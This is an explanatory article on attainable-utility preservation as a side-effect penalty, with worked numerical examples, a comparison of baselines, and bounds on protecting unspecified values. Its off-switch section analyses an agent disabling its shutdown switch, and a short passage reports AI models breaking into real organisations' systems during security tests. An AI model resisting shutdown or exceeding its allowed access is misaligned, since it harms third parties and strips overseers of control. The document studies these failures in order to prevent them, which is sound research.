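# Attainable-utility preservation with random goals as protection for values left out of a model

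## What goes missing when a safety specification is incomplete?

Attainable-utility preservation (AUP) is a method for limiting the harm an artificial agent does when its designers have given it an incomplete goal. While the agent works on its task, it receives a penalty for any action that changes how well it could pursue a set of other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the method in *Conservative Agency* for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. They found that the agent still behaved cautiously when they drew the other goals at random, with no information about what the designers wanted. If that holds generally, the penalty might protect human values that nobody has written down.

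AUP addresses an old problem in the design of such agents, which is that designers state a task as a reward function, a rule that scores what the agent does, but cannot list everything they care about. In a passage that Turner and colleagues quote, Dario Amodei and others pointed out in 2016 that an objective covering one aspect of the environment may give no weight to all the others. An agent that optimises it may then cause major disruption elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task. Some of this damage remains after the designers correct the reward function. If a robotic factory assistant goes to the wrong place, the correction is enough, but it won't repair expensive equipment that the robot has already broken.

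### How an agent plans

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transitions, rewards and a discount factor. For example, a household robot has to reach a door on the far side of a living room, and a vase stands on the floor directly ahead of it. A state records where the robot is and whether the vase is intact. The actions are moves in each direction and a no-op, which means doing nothing. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. In this example, moving onto the vase's square always breaks the vase. The reward function R assigns a number to each pair of state and action. Here it gives 1 for the move that reaches the door, which ends the task, and 0 for everything else. This is the primary reward, the one the designers wrote for the task. The discount factor γ, a number between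 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t.

The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The optimal value function V(s) gives the Q-value of the best action available in s. In symbols:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)], and V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a),

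where s′ is the next state and E is the average over next states, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the door is two moves away through the vase and four moves away around it. The first move straight ahead earns nothing and leaves the robot one move from a reward of 1, so its Q-value is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The first move around the vase has a Q-value of 0.9³, or 0.729, and doing nothing for one step before going straight has a Q-value of 0.81. The robot therefore goes through the vase, not because it malfunctions but because this is the best plan for the reward it has. If the designers had subtracted 2 for breaking the vase, the straight move would have had a Q-value of −2 + 0.9 = −1.1, and the robot would have gone around. The true reward is the reward function that would express everything the people concerned care about. In this example, it includes at least the penalty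 for breaking the vase.

Turner and colleagues define the attainable utility of a reward function as its optimal value, which is the most reward an agent could expect from its current state if it pursued that goal. An agent can compute attainable utilities for goals it never pursues, provided that each goal is a function of the states and actions in its model.

### Proof inside a model

Some researchers want stronger assurance than a well-chosen reward and a round of testing can give. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it. A safety specification defines mathematically, in the world model's terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, or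 bounds the probability that it fails to. For the living room above, which is a very small world model, a specification might require that the vase stay intact with probability at least 0.999, and a verifier could check this by following the robot's plan through every state it can reach.

Any errors in the world model carry over to such a proof, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. They want the model to represent its own uncertainty, and give a simple example of how the verifier could account for it. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, and the system provably meets the specification in the model, then it should do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.001 and n at 100, that is about 90 per cent. They also suggest monitoring the system while it runs and handing control to a trustworthy backup if the model's predictions start to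 fail.

Both precautions concern the specification as written. The 90 per cent is the probability that the robot keeps the rules it has, and does not cover a rule that nobody thought of. Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications on a scale whose top level encodes everything that humans might want in every context, and they consider writing good specifications one of the hard parts of the programme. Proxies are measures that stand in for something hard to define, such as harm. They can track it well in normal situations but stop tracking it once a system optimises them.

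The world model in this framework can be incomplete, but it has to cover all potential future effects that are relevant to the safety specification, in as much detail as the specification and the setting require. This rule is sensible, since no model could contain everything and most of what a model leaves out does no harm. But the specification determines which effects are relevant. If its writers forget one, the people who build the model have no instruction to include it, so it can be missing from both the specification and the model.

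### The vase and the groundwater

The vase is an unspecified value, something people care about that the written specification does not mention. The model still includes it, because each state records whether the vase is intact. Someone who reads the model's variables could notice the vase and add a rule about it. Even a value-agnostic method, one that uses no information about what people want, can detect the break, because breaking the vase changes the model's state.

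Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a world model for a household robot that covers the layouts of homes, the tasks of running them and the constraints on the robot's behaviour. Suppose a robot with such a model strips the varnish from a floor and pours the leftover solvent onto the gravel behind the house. In the model, the container is now empty and the floor is clean, but there is no variable for the groundwater that the solvent sinks into. A world with clean groundwater and a world with contaminated groundwater therefore correspond to the same model state. A verifier could issue a correct proof that the robot met its specification even though the neighbours' well was unusable.

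Groundwater is also an unspecified value, but it is an omitted variable as well, a real feature of the world that the world model does not contain. Someone would have to extend the model before adding groundwater to the specification, because the specification can refer only to what the model represents. Monitoring may not help either, because it compares predictions with observations, and this model makes no prediction about groundwater.

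Computer-security tests in 2026 provided a real example of a description that left out part of the world. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on tests whose instructions described a simulation without internet access, although the connection was live. The company's models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that a Google model also broke into three companies during tests by the same outside evaluator.

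### What optimisation does to the attributes left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives conditions under which an incomplete objective is not tolerable, even if it covers most of what people want. In its model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, each a separate source of utility for a human. The human's utility U rises with every attribute. A state s is possible only if it satisfies the constraint C(s) ≤ 0. The function C also rises with every attribute, so all the attributes draw on the same limited resources. Each attribute has a lower bound. The human gives a robot a proxy objective that depends on only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L, and the robot keeps raising the proxy's value until it approaches the highest value that any possible state allows.

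Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The best possible state has 5 of each, for a total utility of 20. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality, maximizing it gives about 7.1 for each of those two and zero for diversity and well-being, for a total utility of about 14.1. When they start the system from a ranking with high diversity and well-being, total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it began. The same happens for every pair of attributes they try as the proxy.

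Two theorems underlie the example. According to the first, if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lower bound. The short proof is in the paper's supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020). If a missing attribute were still above its lower bound, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the shared resource this freed to increase an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would rise, so the state could not have been final.

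This need not be a disaster, since a lower bound may be quite comfortable. The second theorem gives the conditions for a disaster. Pick any level of utility u, however low. Optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually push the human's utility below u if two things hold:

- For every level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a compact set, which here means a closed and bounded one. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad.
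- At least one attribute missing from the proxy has a low enough lower bound, so that things can get very bad before it stops falling.

Diminishing returns can produce the compactness. For example, it holds if U and C are each sums of separate terms for the attributes, the resources needed to raise an attribute never become negligible, and the utility gained per unit of resource falls towards zero as an attribute grows. The converse of the theorem also holds, so where compactness fails, a robot can fully optimise some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

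The result depends on two strong assumptions, that everything of value competes for one pool of resources and that the optimisation never stops. A robot with a wide room to cross has no reason to hit the vase, and a robot that stops early may leave everyone better off, as happens at the start of the recommendation example. But the result does show that scarce resources and unending optimisation are enough to harm a missing attribute, without any hostility or fault in the optimiser.

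One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is for the robot to hold every attribute outside the proxy at its starting value. If the proxy measures utility with those attributes fixed, any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in the human's utility. They concede that this is hard because the set of attributes is presumably large and unknown. Another remedy lets the human revise the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. Against a worst-case robot, the human can guarantee nothing better than zero gain, by switching it off at once. The human can secure an improvement if the robot wastes no resources, the proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most, and the robot changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react.

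Either way, the robot must be able to hold all L attributes steady, or the human must be able to see them all. The formal model assumes this is possible, because it includes every attribute in the state and leaves only the proxy incomplete, as in the vase example. The groundwater example fits this assumption less well. A robot whose model has no variable for groundwater cannot deliberately trade it away or follow an instruction to hold it constant, but it may still ruin it by choosing the easiest way to empty a container.

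AUP is meant to give the benefit of holding things constant without a list of those things. Turner and colleagues treat writing a reward function as a game of several rounds, in which designers propose a reward, watch what the agent does and correct the reward. On this view, the agent must preserve its ability to do well after the correction. Spilled paint hampers the many goals that involve a clean floor, and a broken vase hampers every goal that involves the vase. Turner and colleagues therefore argue that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the correct one, even though it knows nothing about the correct goal and even if that goal is not in the set of arbitrary goals. In their formal setting, the correct goal, like the random ones, is a reward function over the states and actions of a single Markov decision process. The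 more ambitious claim is that even when the correct goal is not restricted in this way, an agent that preserves its ability to pursue enough random goals will spare the groundwater as well as the vase.

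## How does attainable-utility preservation work?

Whether preserving random goals also preserves the right one depends on how the agent measures its ability to pursue a goal and what it compares that ability with. In Turner and colleagues' method, the designers supply a primary reward R and a finite set of auxiliary goals, which are reward functions that the agent does not pursue. For each auxiliary goal i, the agent keeps a separate Q-function, Qᵢ, which gives each action's Q-value for that goal.

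### The formula

The penalty for taking action a in state s compares the Q-value of that action with the Q-value of the no-op, written ∅, and adds up the differences over all the auxiliary goals:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts. A Q-value is calculated assuming optimal action from the next step on, so the Q-value of the no-op is what the goal is worth if the agent idles for only one step.

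Doubling all the auxiliary rewards would double this sum without changing what any goal favours. Turner and colleagues therefore divide it by a scaling term. If the auxiliary rewards are all positive, the designers can use the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals after a no-op:

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

They can also use the penalty of some mild action, so that every other action counts as a multiple of it. The reward that the agent finally optimises is

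AUP reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

where λ is zero or more and sets the weight of the penalty. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designers' belief about how wrong the primary reward might be.

A large enough primary reward can still outweigh the penalty, which some tasks require. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that has to make an omelette. A strict ban on irreversible changes would stop it from breaking the eggs. With a penalty of the right weight, the agent would break eggs to make the omelette but wouldn't break a vase to save a few steps.

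With the total-ability scale, λ has an upper limit in tasks that end when the agent reaches its target. The agent can earn no auxiliary reward after the task ends, so its last move reduces all the auxiliary Q-values to zero, and the penalty for that move equals the scale. For a task worth 1, the agent receives 1 − λ for finishing, so it never finishes if λ is above 1. Turner and colleagues suggest that designers lower λ gradually until the agent behaves effectively, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough.

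### A vase in numbers

Suppose that a vase is intact in state A and broken in state B. From A the agent can stay, which is the no-op, or move to B, and there is no way back. The discount factor is 0.9. Three auxiliary goals give different rewards for each step the agent spends in A or B:

| Goal | Reward per step in A | Reward per step in B | Q-value of staying | Q-value of moving | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
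| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 8.00 | 2.60 | 5.40 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 7.86 | 8.40 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5.00 | 4.10 | 0.90 |
| Total | | | 20.86 | | 6.84 |

A reward of r at every step, starting now, is worth r/(1 − 0.9), or 10r. For goal 1 the best plan is to stay in A forever, which is worth 8. Moving earns 0.8 for the current step and 0.2 for every later one, so its Q-value is 0.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.6. For goal 2 the best plan is to move at once, which is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4. Staying for one step first gives 0.3 + 0.9 × 8.4 = 7.86. Goal 3 works like goal 1, with a smaller gap between the states.

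The differences add up to 6.84 and the scale is 20.86, so breaking the vase changes the agent's total ability by about a third. With λ at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the penalty is about 0.22.

Under each of the first two goals, the rewards at A and B differ by 0.6 per step, but goal 1 contributes ten times as much to the penalty. Under goal 1, the agent that moves loses 0.6 at every later step, for a total discounted loss of 0.9 × 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 5.4. Under goal 2, the agent that stays can still move at the next step, so it misses the extra 0.6 only once, for a loss of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. An irreversible loss therefore weighs 1/(1 − γ) times as much as a delay of one step. That is 10 times here, and 250 times at the discount of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues use by default.

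Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) prove a related bound in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. If the agent can reliably get from either of two states to the other in at most k steps, then for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1, the attainable utilities of the two states differ by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the limit is 1 for one step and 1.9 for two steps, whereas an irreversible change can make a difference of up to 10. So an agent incurs only a small penalty for moving a crate that it could easily put back.

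A penalty of 0.22 would be enough to make the household robot in the earlier living-room example go around the vase. The AUP reward for reaching the door is only 0.33, because that move ends the task. Ignoring the small penalties for ordinary steps, going through the vase is now worth −0.22 + 0.9 × 0.33, or about 0.08, while going around it is worth 0.729 × 0.33, or about 0.24.

These figures depend partly on the scale. If the designers add 1 to every reward of all three auxiliary goals, the differences stay the same but the scale rises by 30, to 50.86. The penalty for breaking the vase then falls to 0.09, although neither the vase nor the goals' preferences have changed. Turner and colleagues prove that such shifts have no effect if the scale is the penalty of some action. Their 2020 version drops the scale and averages the differences over the goals. In the example the average is 2.28,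 so a λ of 0.1, the usual final value in that work, gives a penalty of 0.23. A value of λ from one version therefore can't be used in the other.

### Learning the Q-values

The agent doesn't know any of these Q-values at the start. In small environments it can estimate them by Q-learning, a standard method that corrects a table of estimates after every step. The procedure of Turner and colleagues runs as follows:

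1. The designers choose the auxiliary goals. In the experiments, they draw 30 reward functions at random, each of which assigns every state a number between 0 and 1.
2. The agent takes an action a in state s and observes the next state s′.
3. For each auxiliary goal, it calculates a target, Rᵢ(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of Qᵢ(s′, a′). This is the earlier formula for a Q-value, with the observed next state and the current estimates filled in.
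4. It moves its old estimate of Qᵢ(s, a) towards the target by a fraction α of the distance between them.
5. It uses the auxiliary estimates to calculate the AUP reward for the step, and updates a further Q-function for that reward in the same way.
6. It repeats this from step 2. In the experiments it acts at random for 4,000 episodes, and for another 2,000 it mostly chooses the action with the highest estimated value under the AUP reward.

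Each step updates the estimates for every goal, because the agent can calculate the reward for that step under each goal, whichever one it was pursuing. In the vase example, suppose all estimates start at zero and α is 1, so each target replaces the old estimate. Under goal 1, repeated steps in B raise the estimate for B to 0.2, then 0.38, then 0.542, and eventually close to 2. The estimate for moving from A to B is 0.8 after the first move and approaches 2.6 as the agent repeats the move in later episodes.

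Turner and colleagues prove that the procedure converges if there are finitely many states and actions, the agent explores enough and α shrinks at a suitable rate. The auxiliary Q-values converge first, which fixes the penalty and the AUP reward. The Q-values for the AUP reward then converge too. The theorem guarantees that the agent learns to optimise the AUP reward, but not that this reward prevents harm.

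A table is impractical for the large game worlds of the 2020 paper, which have billions of states, so Turner and colleagues use neural networks and train in phases. The agent first explores at random for 100,000 steps, and they use its observations to build a single auxiliary goal. It learns the Q-function for that goal over the next million steps. They then freeze this Q-function and train a new agent on the AUP reward for 3.9 million steps, while λ rises steadily from 0.001 to 0.1. The agent learns the task while the penalty is small, then has to find ways to earn the same reward with fewer side effects. If λ is too large, the agent has no time to adapt and does nothing.

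### The comparison with doing nothing

Krakovna and colleagues separate such penalties into two parts. The baseline is the state the agent compares the present state to, and the deviation measure determines how much a difference between the two counts. The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. But the world also changes without the agent, and this baseline gives the agent a reason to prevent those changes. In one of their test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, who will eat it. An agent that uses the starting state as its baseline takes the sushi off the belt.

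Another baseline is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, the customer gets the sushi, because this would have happened anyway. But suppose a vase is about to fall off the belt and the agent earns its reward for rescuing it. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the agent is penalized at every step that the vase stays intact. Once it has its reward, it puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

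AUP instead compares each action with a no-op at the same moment. The agent incurs a penalty for the rescue once, when it earns the reward, and has no reason to undo the rescue afterwards. Doing nothing never incurs a penalty, so the agent also has no reason to interfere with the sushi.

This baseline also has problems. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that doing nothing isn't always safe, since a car on a motorway probably crashes if its driver stops acting. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where taking the no-op at any moment leads to a crash. The agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. It could also incur a penalty at every step for not crashing. The blog post *Attainable Utility Preservation* attributes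 this to the wrong choice of inactive behaviour, not to the step-by-step comparison. Following the road would be a better default than letting go of the wheel, but Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that such a default is hard to define for tasks in general.

Lindner and colleagues also point out a problem with chaotic environments, where small causes have large effects. If walking across a room eventually changes the weather, every action leads to a very different future from the no-op. A high λ then stops the agent from acting at all, and a low λ allows real damage along with the harmless changes. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting consequences, because it can foresee more of the differences.

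Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, changes the comparison for an agent that cannot observe the whole state. His agent has five objectives in strict order of priority, and a version of the AUP penalty comes fourth, just above the task. The agent's belief assigns a probability to each possible state. In the single-round version, the penalty is the average change in the expected value of a set of auxiliary utilities between the belief before an action and the belief after it. It measures how good the expected state is for each utility, not how much the agent could achieve from there. The no-op is purely symbolic. The agent can't choose it, and it leaves the world exactly as it was. This avoids the crashing car, but changes that happen in the world on their own during the step would then count towards the penalty.

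### Why gains count as well as losses

The penalty counts gains in attainable utility as well as losses. In the vase example, counting only losses would remove the 0.54 from goal 2 and reduce the penalty slightly, from 0.22 to 0.20. The main reason for counting gains is that the designers must be able to correct the agent. If they are about to switch it off, avoiding the shutdown raises its attainable utility for almost every auxiliary goal compared with doing nothing, because an agent that has been switched off cannot pursue any goal. A penalty on losses alone would then be zero, whereas a penalty on any change gives the agent a reason to accept the shutdown. The agent still has no reason to shut itself down, because doing nothing carries no penalty.

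Attainable-utility preservation also penalizes beneficial changes. Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalizing gains as well as losses can hinder an agent from improving its surroundings more than penalizing losses alone would. Lindner and colleagues note that an impact can be neutral or good. Because the penalty uses an absolute difference, it doesn't distinguish repairs from breakages, so the designers have to rely on the primary reward to outweigh the penalty for a worthwhile repair.

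However, a gain brings a large penalty only if the chance to make it would disappear during the no-op. In the vase example, breaking the vase increases what the agent can achieve under goal 2, but the agent could make the same gain one step later, so the difference is only a delay. This limit on the penalty weakens the protection of the off-switch, because a shutdown usually takes more than one step.

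### Delayed effects

Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem using an agent that will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on. If the agent does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, and the auxiliary Q-value of the no-op includes the reward it would get by doing so. Turner and colleagues therefore put the difference between disabling the switch and waiting at only 1, whereas comparing disabling the switch with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at a discount of 0.9.

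*Attainable Utility Preservation* solves this problem with rollouts, in which the agent simulates a series of steps with a model of its environment. In one simulation the agent disables the switch and then waits, and in the other it only waits, for the same total number of steps. In the paper's example, these are one action and four waits, and five waits. The agent then compares the auxiliary Q-values at the end of each simulation. After five waits it is off and can achieve nothing, so disabling the switch brings a large penalty. The learning procedure described above has no such model and uses the one-step comparison, so without further changes it doesn't protect the off-switch.

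Krakovna and colleagues give a similar example involving a loss. An agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and two steps later the vase falls off and breaks. Right after the action, the vase is still intact and the agent could take it off the belt, so the attainable utilities have hardly changed. By the time the vase breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline for the next comparison.

With rollouts, the result depends on when the comparison takes place. Take the values from goal 1 above, with 8 for an intact vase and 2 for a broken one, and suppose the agent could save the vase until the moment it breaks. A comparison after one wait gives a difference of zero, but after two waits it gives 6. Damage that occurs after the end of the simulation never counts. Krakovna and colleagues therefore average the attainable utility over all future waiting times:

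(1 − γ) · Σₖ γ^k · V(sₖ),

where sₖ is the state after k no-ops and the sum starts at k = 0. The vase then contributes 0.9² × 6, or 4.86, so later damage counts for less but never drops out completely.

Rollouts can also discourage an agent from preventing damage that it has set in motion. Lindner and colleagues give an example from later work by Krakovna, in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent incurs a penalty for the vase when it opens the door, even if it then closes the door. Closing the door may even bring a second penalty, because the vase survives in that simulation but breaks in the one where the agent does nothing. Lindner and colleagues conclude that no existing baseline allows useful offsetting, such as closing the door, while ruling out harmful offsetting.

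### Relative reachability as a special case

Krakovna and colleagues' deviation measure, relative reachability, is older than AUP and tracks which states the agent can still reach. In a deterministic environment, the reachability of a state is γ^N, where N is the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get there, or zero if there is no route. The measure averages the loss of reachability across all states compared with the baseline, counting a gain in any state's reachability as zero.

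With two vases, for example, there are four states, depending on which vases are intact. Without discounting, the reachability of a state is 1 if there is any route to it and 0 otherwise. Breaking the first vase rules out two of the four states, the one with both vases intact and the one with only the other vase broken, so the loss is 0.5. Breaking the second as well raises the total loss to 0.75. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, reaches its maximum when the first vase breaks, so breaking a hundred more would not increase it.

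AUP gives the same measure if the designers choose one auxiliary goal for each state, with a reward of 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise, and count only losses. The highest discounted reward the agent can earn for such a goal is γ^N if it can collect the reward only once. It would earn more if it could stay in the state or return to it, so Turner and colleagues cap these Q-values at 1 when they reproduce the measure.

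Relative reachability can also use other baselines and count gains as well as losses. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) writes that relative reachability would also pass all five of the tests on which he and his co-authors compared the two methods if it used AUP's step-by-step baseline and absolute differences. AUP's advantage on those tests therefore came from these two choices, not from its more general goals. The general goals may matter more in large environments. Exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, so doubling the number of states quadruples the number of values, whereas AUP needs only one Q-function for each auxiliary goal.

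## Why might random goals protect a goal nobody wrote down?

The argument for random goals is easiest to test when the world model contains everything people care about, so assume for now that it does, as in the vase example but not the groundwater one. The only problem is then that nobody has written down the true reward.

### Specification as a repeated game

Turner and colleagues describe a game of repeated corrections in which the aim is low regret over all the rounds. Regret is the difference between the most reward the agent could have collected and the reward it did collect, both measured by the true reward function.

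Suppose the true reward is 0.8 for each step with an intact vase and 0.2 for each step with a broken one. The robot breaks the vase at once, and the designers correct its reward ten steps later. With a discount factor of 0.996, the total loss is 0.6 × 0.996/(1 − 0.996), or about 149, and the correction recovers none of it. Suppose instead that the robot goes to the wrong place, which also reduces the true reward by 0.6 per step, but it can return in one step. The loss then stops soon after the correction and totals about 5.9. Designers who expect to make mistakes can therefore tolerate fewer irreversible errors than reversible ones.

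Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, turn this idea into a game with a single correction. The agent knows the probability distribution D from which the true reward is drawn, but learns nothing more about that reward until a human reveals it at a random time. After this correction, the agent follows the best policy for the true reward. They prove that the agent's expected score is the sum of the reward it collects before the correction, averaged over D, and its average ability to pursue a goal from D, starting from its state when the correction arrives. A good policy therefore gives up some immediate reward to keep many possible goals attainable. If the correction never comes, the agent can do no better than pursue the average reward.

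AUP loosely resembles this solution, with the primary reward in place of the average and the penalty in place of the second part. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli have not derived AUP, or any other existing method, as the solution to the game. They call the choice of baseline more an art than a science and concede that D is hard to specify in practice. AUP also penalises gains in the agent's abilities, whereas in the game more ability is always better for the agent. The game can leave out the danger of such gains because the human always gets to reveal the true reward. Outside the game, they point out, an agent that builds up its own abilities may prevent the human from correcting its reward.

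In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner agreed that the method assumes people have some control over the agent, since an agent that nobody can correct will pursue its imperfect goal indefinitely. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that when a robot breaks a vase, the vase's owners lose something, but AUP measures what the robot can do. Turner replied that if people can redirect the robot, its ability to pursue the true goal limits how far their own prospects can fall. He added that the robot's abilities and people's don't always match, because a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than a person can.

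### Why attainable utilities might move together

The argument also depends on a link between arbitrary goals and the true one. Turner and colleagues start with everyday examples: time spent reading can't be spent on woodworking, and someone on a hike can't get to the airport quickly. They then ask whether the attainable utilities of many different goals are correlated in a formal sense, and leave the question open. On AXRP, Turner said he had no formal answer when he wrote the 2019 paper, only intuitive cases. For example, an agent that dies can't pursue either of two goals, and an agent that becomes faster can probably pursue both better.

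Such cases have a common structure because all goals share the same transition function. From any state, the agent can follow a certain set of paths, which is the same whatever the goal. A goal's attainable utility is the value of the best path in that set, as measured by that goal. If an action removes some paths and adds none, no goal can become more attainable, and any goal that has lost all its best paths becomes less attainable.

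Turner and colleagues' 2020 paper, which tests AUP in the video-game environment SafeLife, proves part of this with the bound on reversible changes mentioned earlier. If the agent can reliably move between two states in either direction within k steps, the attainable utility of any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between those states by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ).

In the proof, an agent in state s would rather be in state s′, which is at most k steps away. It can go there and then pursue its goal. At worst it earns nothing on the way, so V(s) is at least γ^k · V(s′). The advantage of starting in s′ is therefore at most (1 − γ^k) · V(s′), and V(s′) can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), the value of earning 1 at every step. The same argument applies with s and s′ swapped.

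The bound is 1 − γ^k of the largest possible value, or about 4 per cent with a discount factor of 0.996 and ten steps each way. Since the proposition holds for every goal, it also holds for the true reward, whatever that is. A robot that moves a chair and can quickly put it back has hardly changed how well it could serve its owners after a correction. But the bound grows in proportion to the range of the rewards, and it applies only if the robot is certain to be able to return, not just likely to. It also leaves out whatever the owners lose while the chair is in the wrong place.

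Turner and colleagues note that an agent could limit the loss of true value by always preserving its route back to the initial state, but irreversible dynamics often make this impossible. Turner's thesis adds a bound on the difference in attainable utility between two states, which can apply even when there is no way back. The difference is small if, whatever policy the agent follows, the same policy leads it through mostly the same states from both starting points. For example, if two one-way doors lead into the same corridor, the choice of door matters for only one step, so the attainable utility of any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs by at most 1.

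Both bounds use facts about the states to show that every goal remains nearly as attainable as before. AUP relies on the reverse inference, that if the attainability of the sampled goals changes little, so does that of the true reward. Turner proves a weak result in this direction. He treats the penalty as an estimate of the average change in attainability over the whole distribution of goals, and shows that for a continuous distribution this average is zero only if the action and the no-op lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. With enough random goals, any change in the model's state therefore has some effect on the penalty, but the average change can be small even when the attainability of one goal changes a lot.

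### The true reward as one more draw

Suppose the true reward came from the same distribution as the auxiliary goals. A bound then follows by symmetry, although Turner and colleagues' papers do not derive it. For a state and an action fixed before the goals are drawn, define the change in a goal as the absolute difference between the Q-values of the action and the no-op. The changes in the n auxiliary goals and the true reward all come from the same process, so each of the n + 1 has the same chance of being the largest. The change in the true reward exceeds all the others with probability at most 1/(n + 1). This bound is 1/31, or about 3 per cent, for the 30 goals that Turner and colleagues use by default, about 17 per cent for five goals, and 50 per cent for one. Because the sum of the auxiliary changes is never smaller than the largest of them, the unscaled penalty with 30 goals is at least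 as large as the true change in at least about 97 per cent of cases.

However, an AUP agent chooses its actions after the goals are drawn, by learning which actions have low penalties and preferring them. Suppose it has a hundred shortcuts, and each would ruin one goal in ten, independently of the others. Any given shortcut has about a 4 per cent chance (0.9³⁰) of ruining none of the 30 sampled goals, and only a 0.4 per cent chance of sparing them all while ruining the true reward. But the chance that at least one of the hundred appears harmless is about 99 per cent. If the agent finds and takes such a shortcut, the chance that it ruins the true reward is 10 per cent, about three times the original bound.

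Designers could fix this by drawing more goals. With 88 goals, the chance that any of the hundred shortcuts appears harmless falls below 1 per cent. The number of goals needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of shortcuts, so about 240 would be enough for a billion shortcuts.

The assumption about the true reward is much harder to repair. Someone who wants the vase intact wants it intact wherever the robot is standing, but a random goal gives every state an independent number, even when two states differ only in the robot's position. In a model with 10,000 states, half of them with an intact vase, a random goal's average rewards over the intact and broken halves typically differ by about 0.006. In the vase example they differ by 0.6, which is about a hundred standard deviations from the mean difference for random goals. A bound that treats human values as a typical draw therefore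 gives no assurance about them. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, also observe that AUP has no formal guarantee on how often violations occur. They prove a guarantee for a related penalty, but it depends on observed losses, not on random goals.

### Could a random goal come close to the true one?

Even if the true reward isn't a typical draw, a large enough sample might contain a goal that resembles it. Research on transfer learning, in which an agent reuses what it learned on one task for another, shows how close the resemblance has to be. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* relies on similar rewards having similar Q-values when the transitions are the same. If two reward functions never differ by more than δ, their optimal Q-values never differ by more than δ/(1 − γ).

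By the formula for Q-values, the largest gap between the two sets, G, satisfies G ≤ δ + γG, and rearranging gives G ≤ δ/(1 − γ). *SF-DQN* (2024) writes out this proof along the same lines as *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

Neither paper derives the following bound for AUP. The penalty for a goal is the difference between two Q-values. If an auxiliary goal lies within δ of the true reward everywhere, each of these Q-values is within δ/(1 − γ) of the corresponding Q-value for the true reward. The difference for the true reward can therefore exceed the difference for that goal by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.996 and δ at 0.02, this is 10, while the largest possible change is close to 250, so a sample containing such a goal would offer real protection.

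But random sampling almost never produces such a goal. A random number between 0 and 1 falls within 0.02 of a given value with a probability of at most 0.04, and a random goal has to do this at every state. With ten states, the probability is at most 0.04¹⁰, or about one in a hundred trillion. A looser standard doesn't help much. If δ is 0.25, the error can reach 125, half the scale, and the chance of a match is still only about one in a million for 20 states. Doubling the number of states squares these probabilities, so even a modest environment would require more random goals than anyone could feasibly sample.

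Turner and colleagues make the same point without the calculation. They write that if attainable utilities were mostly uncorrelated, one would expect to draw an enormous number of goals before finding one that resembled a rule against side effects. Yet five goals were enough in one of their gridworlds, so drawing such a goal by chance can't explain that result.

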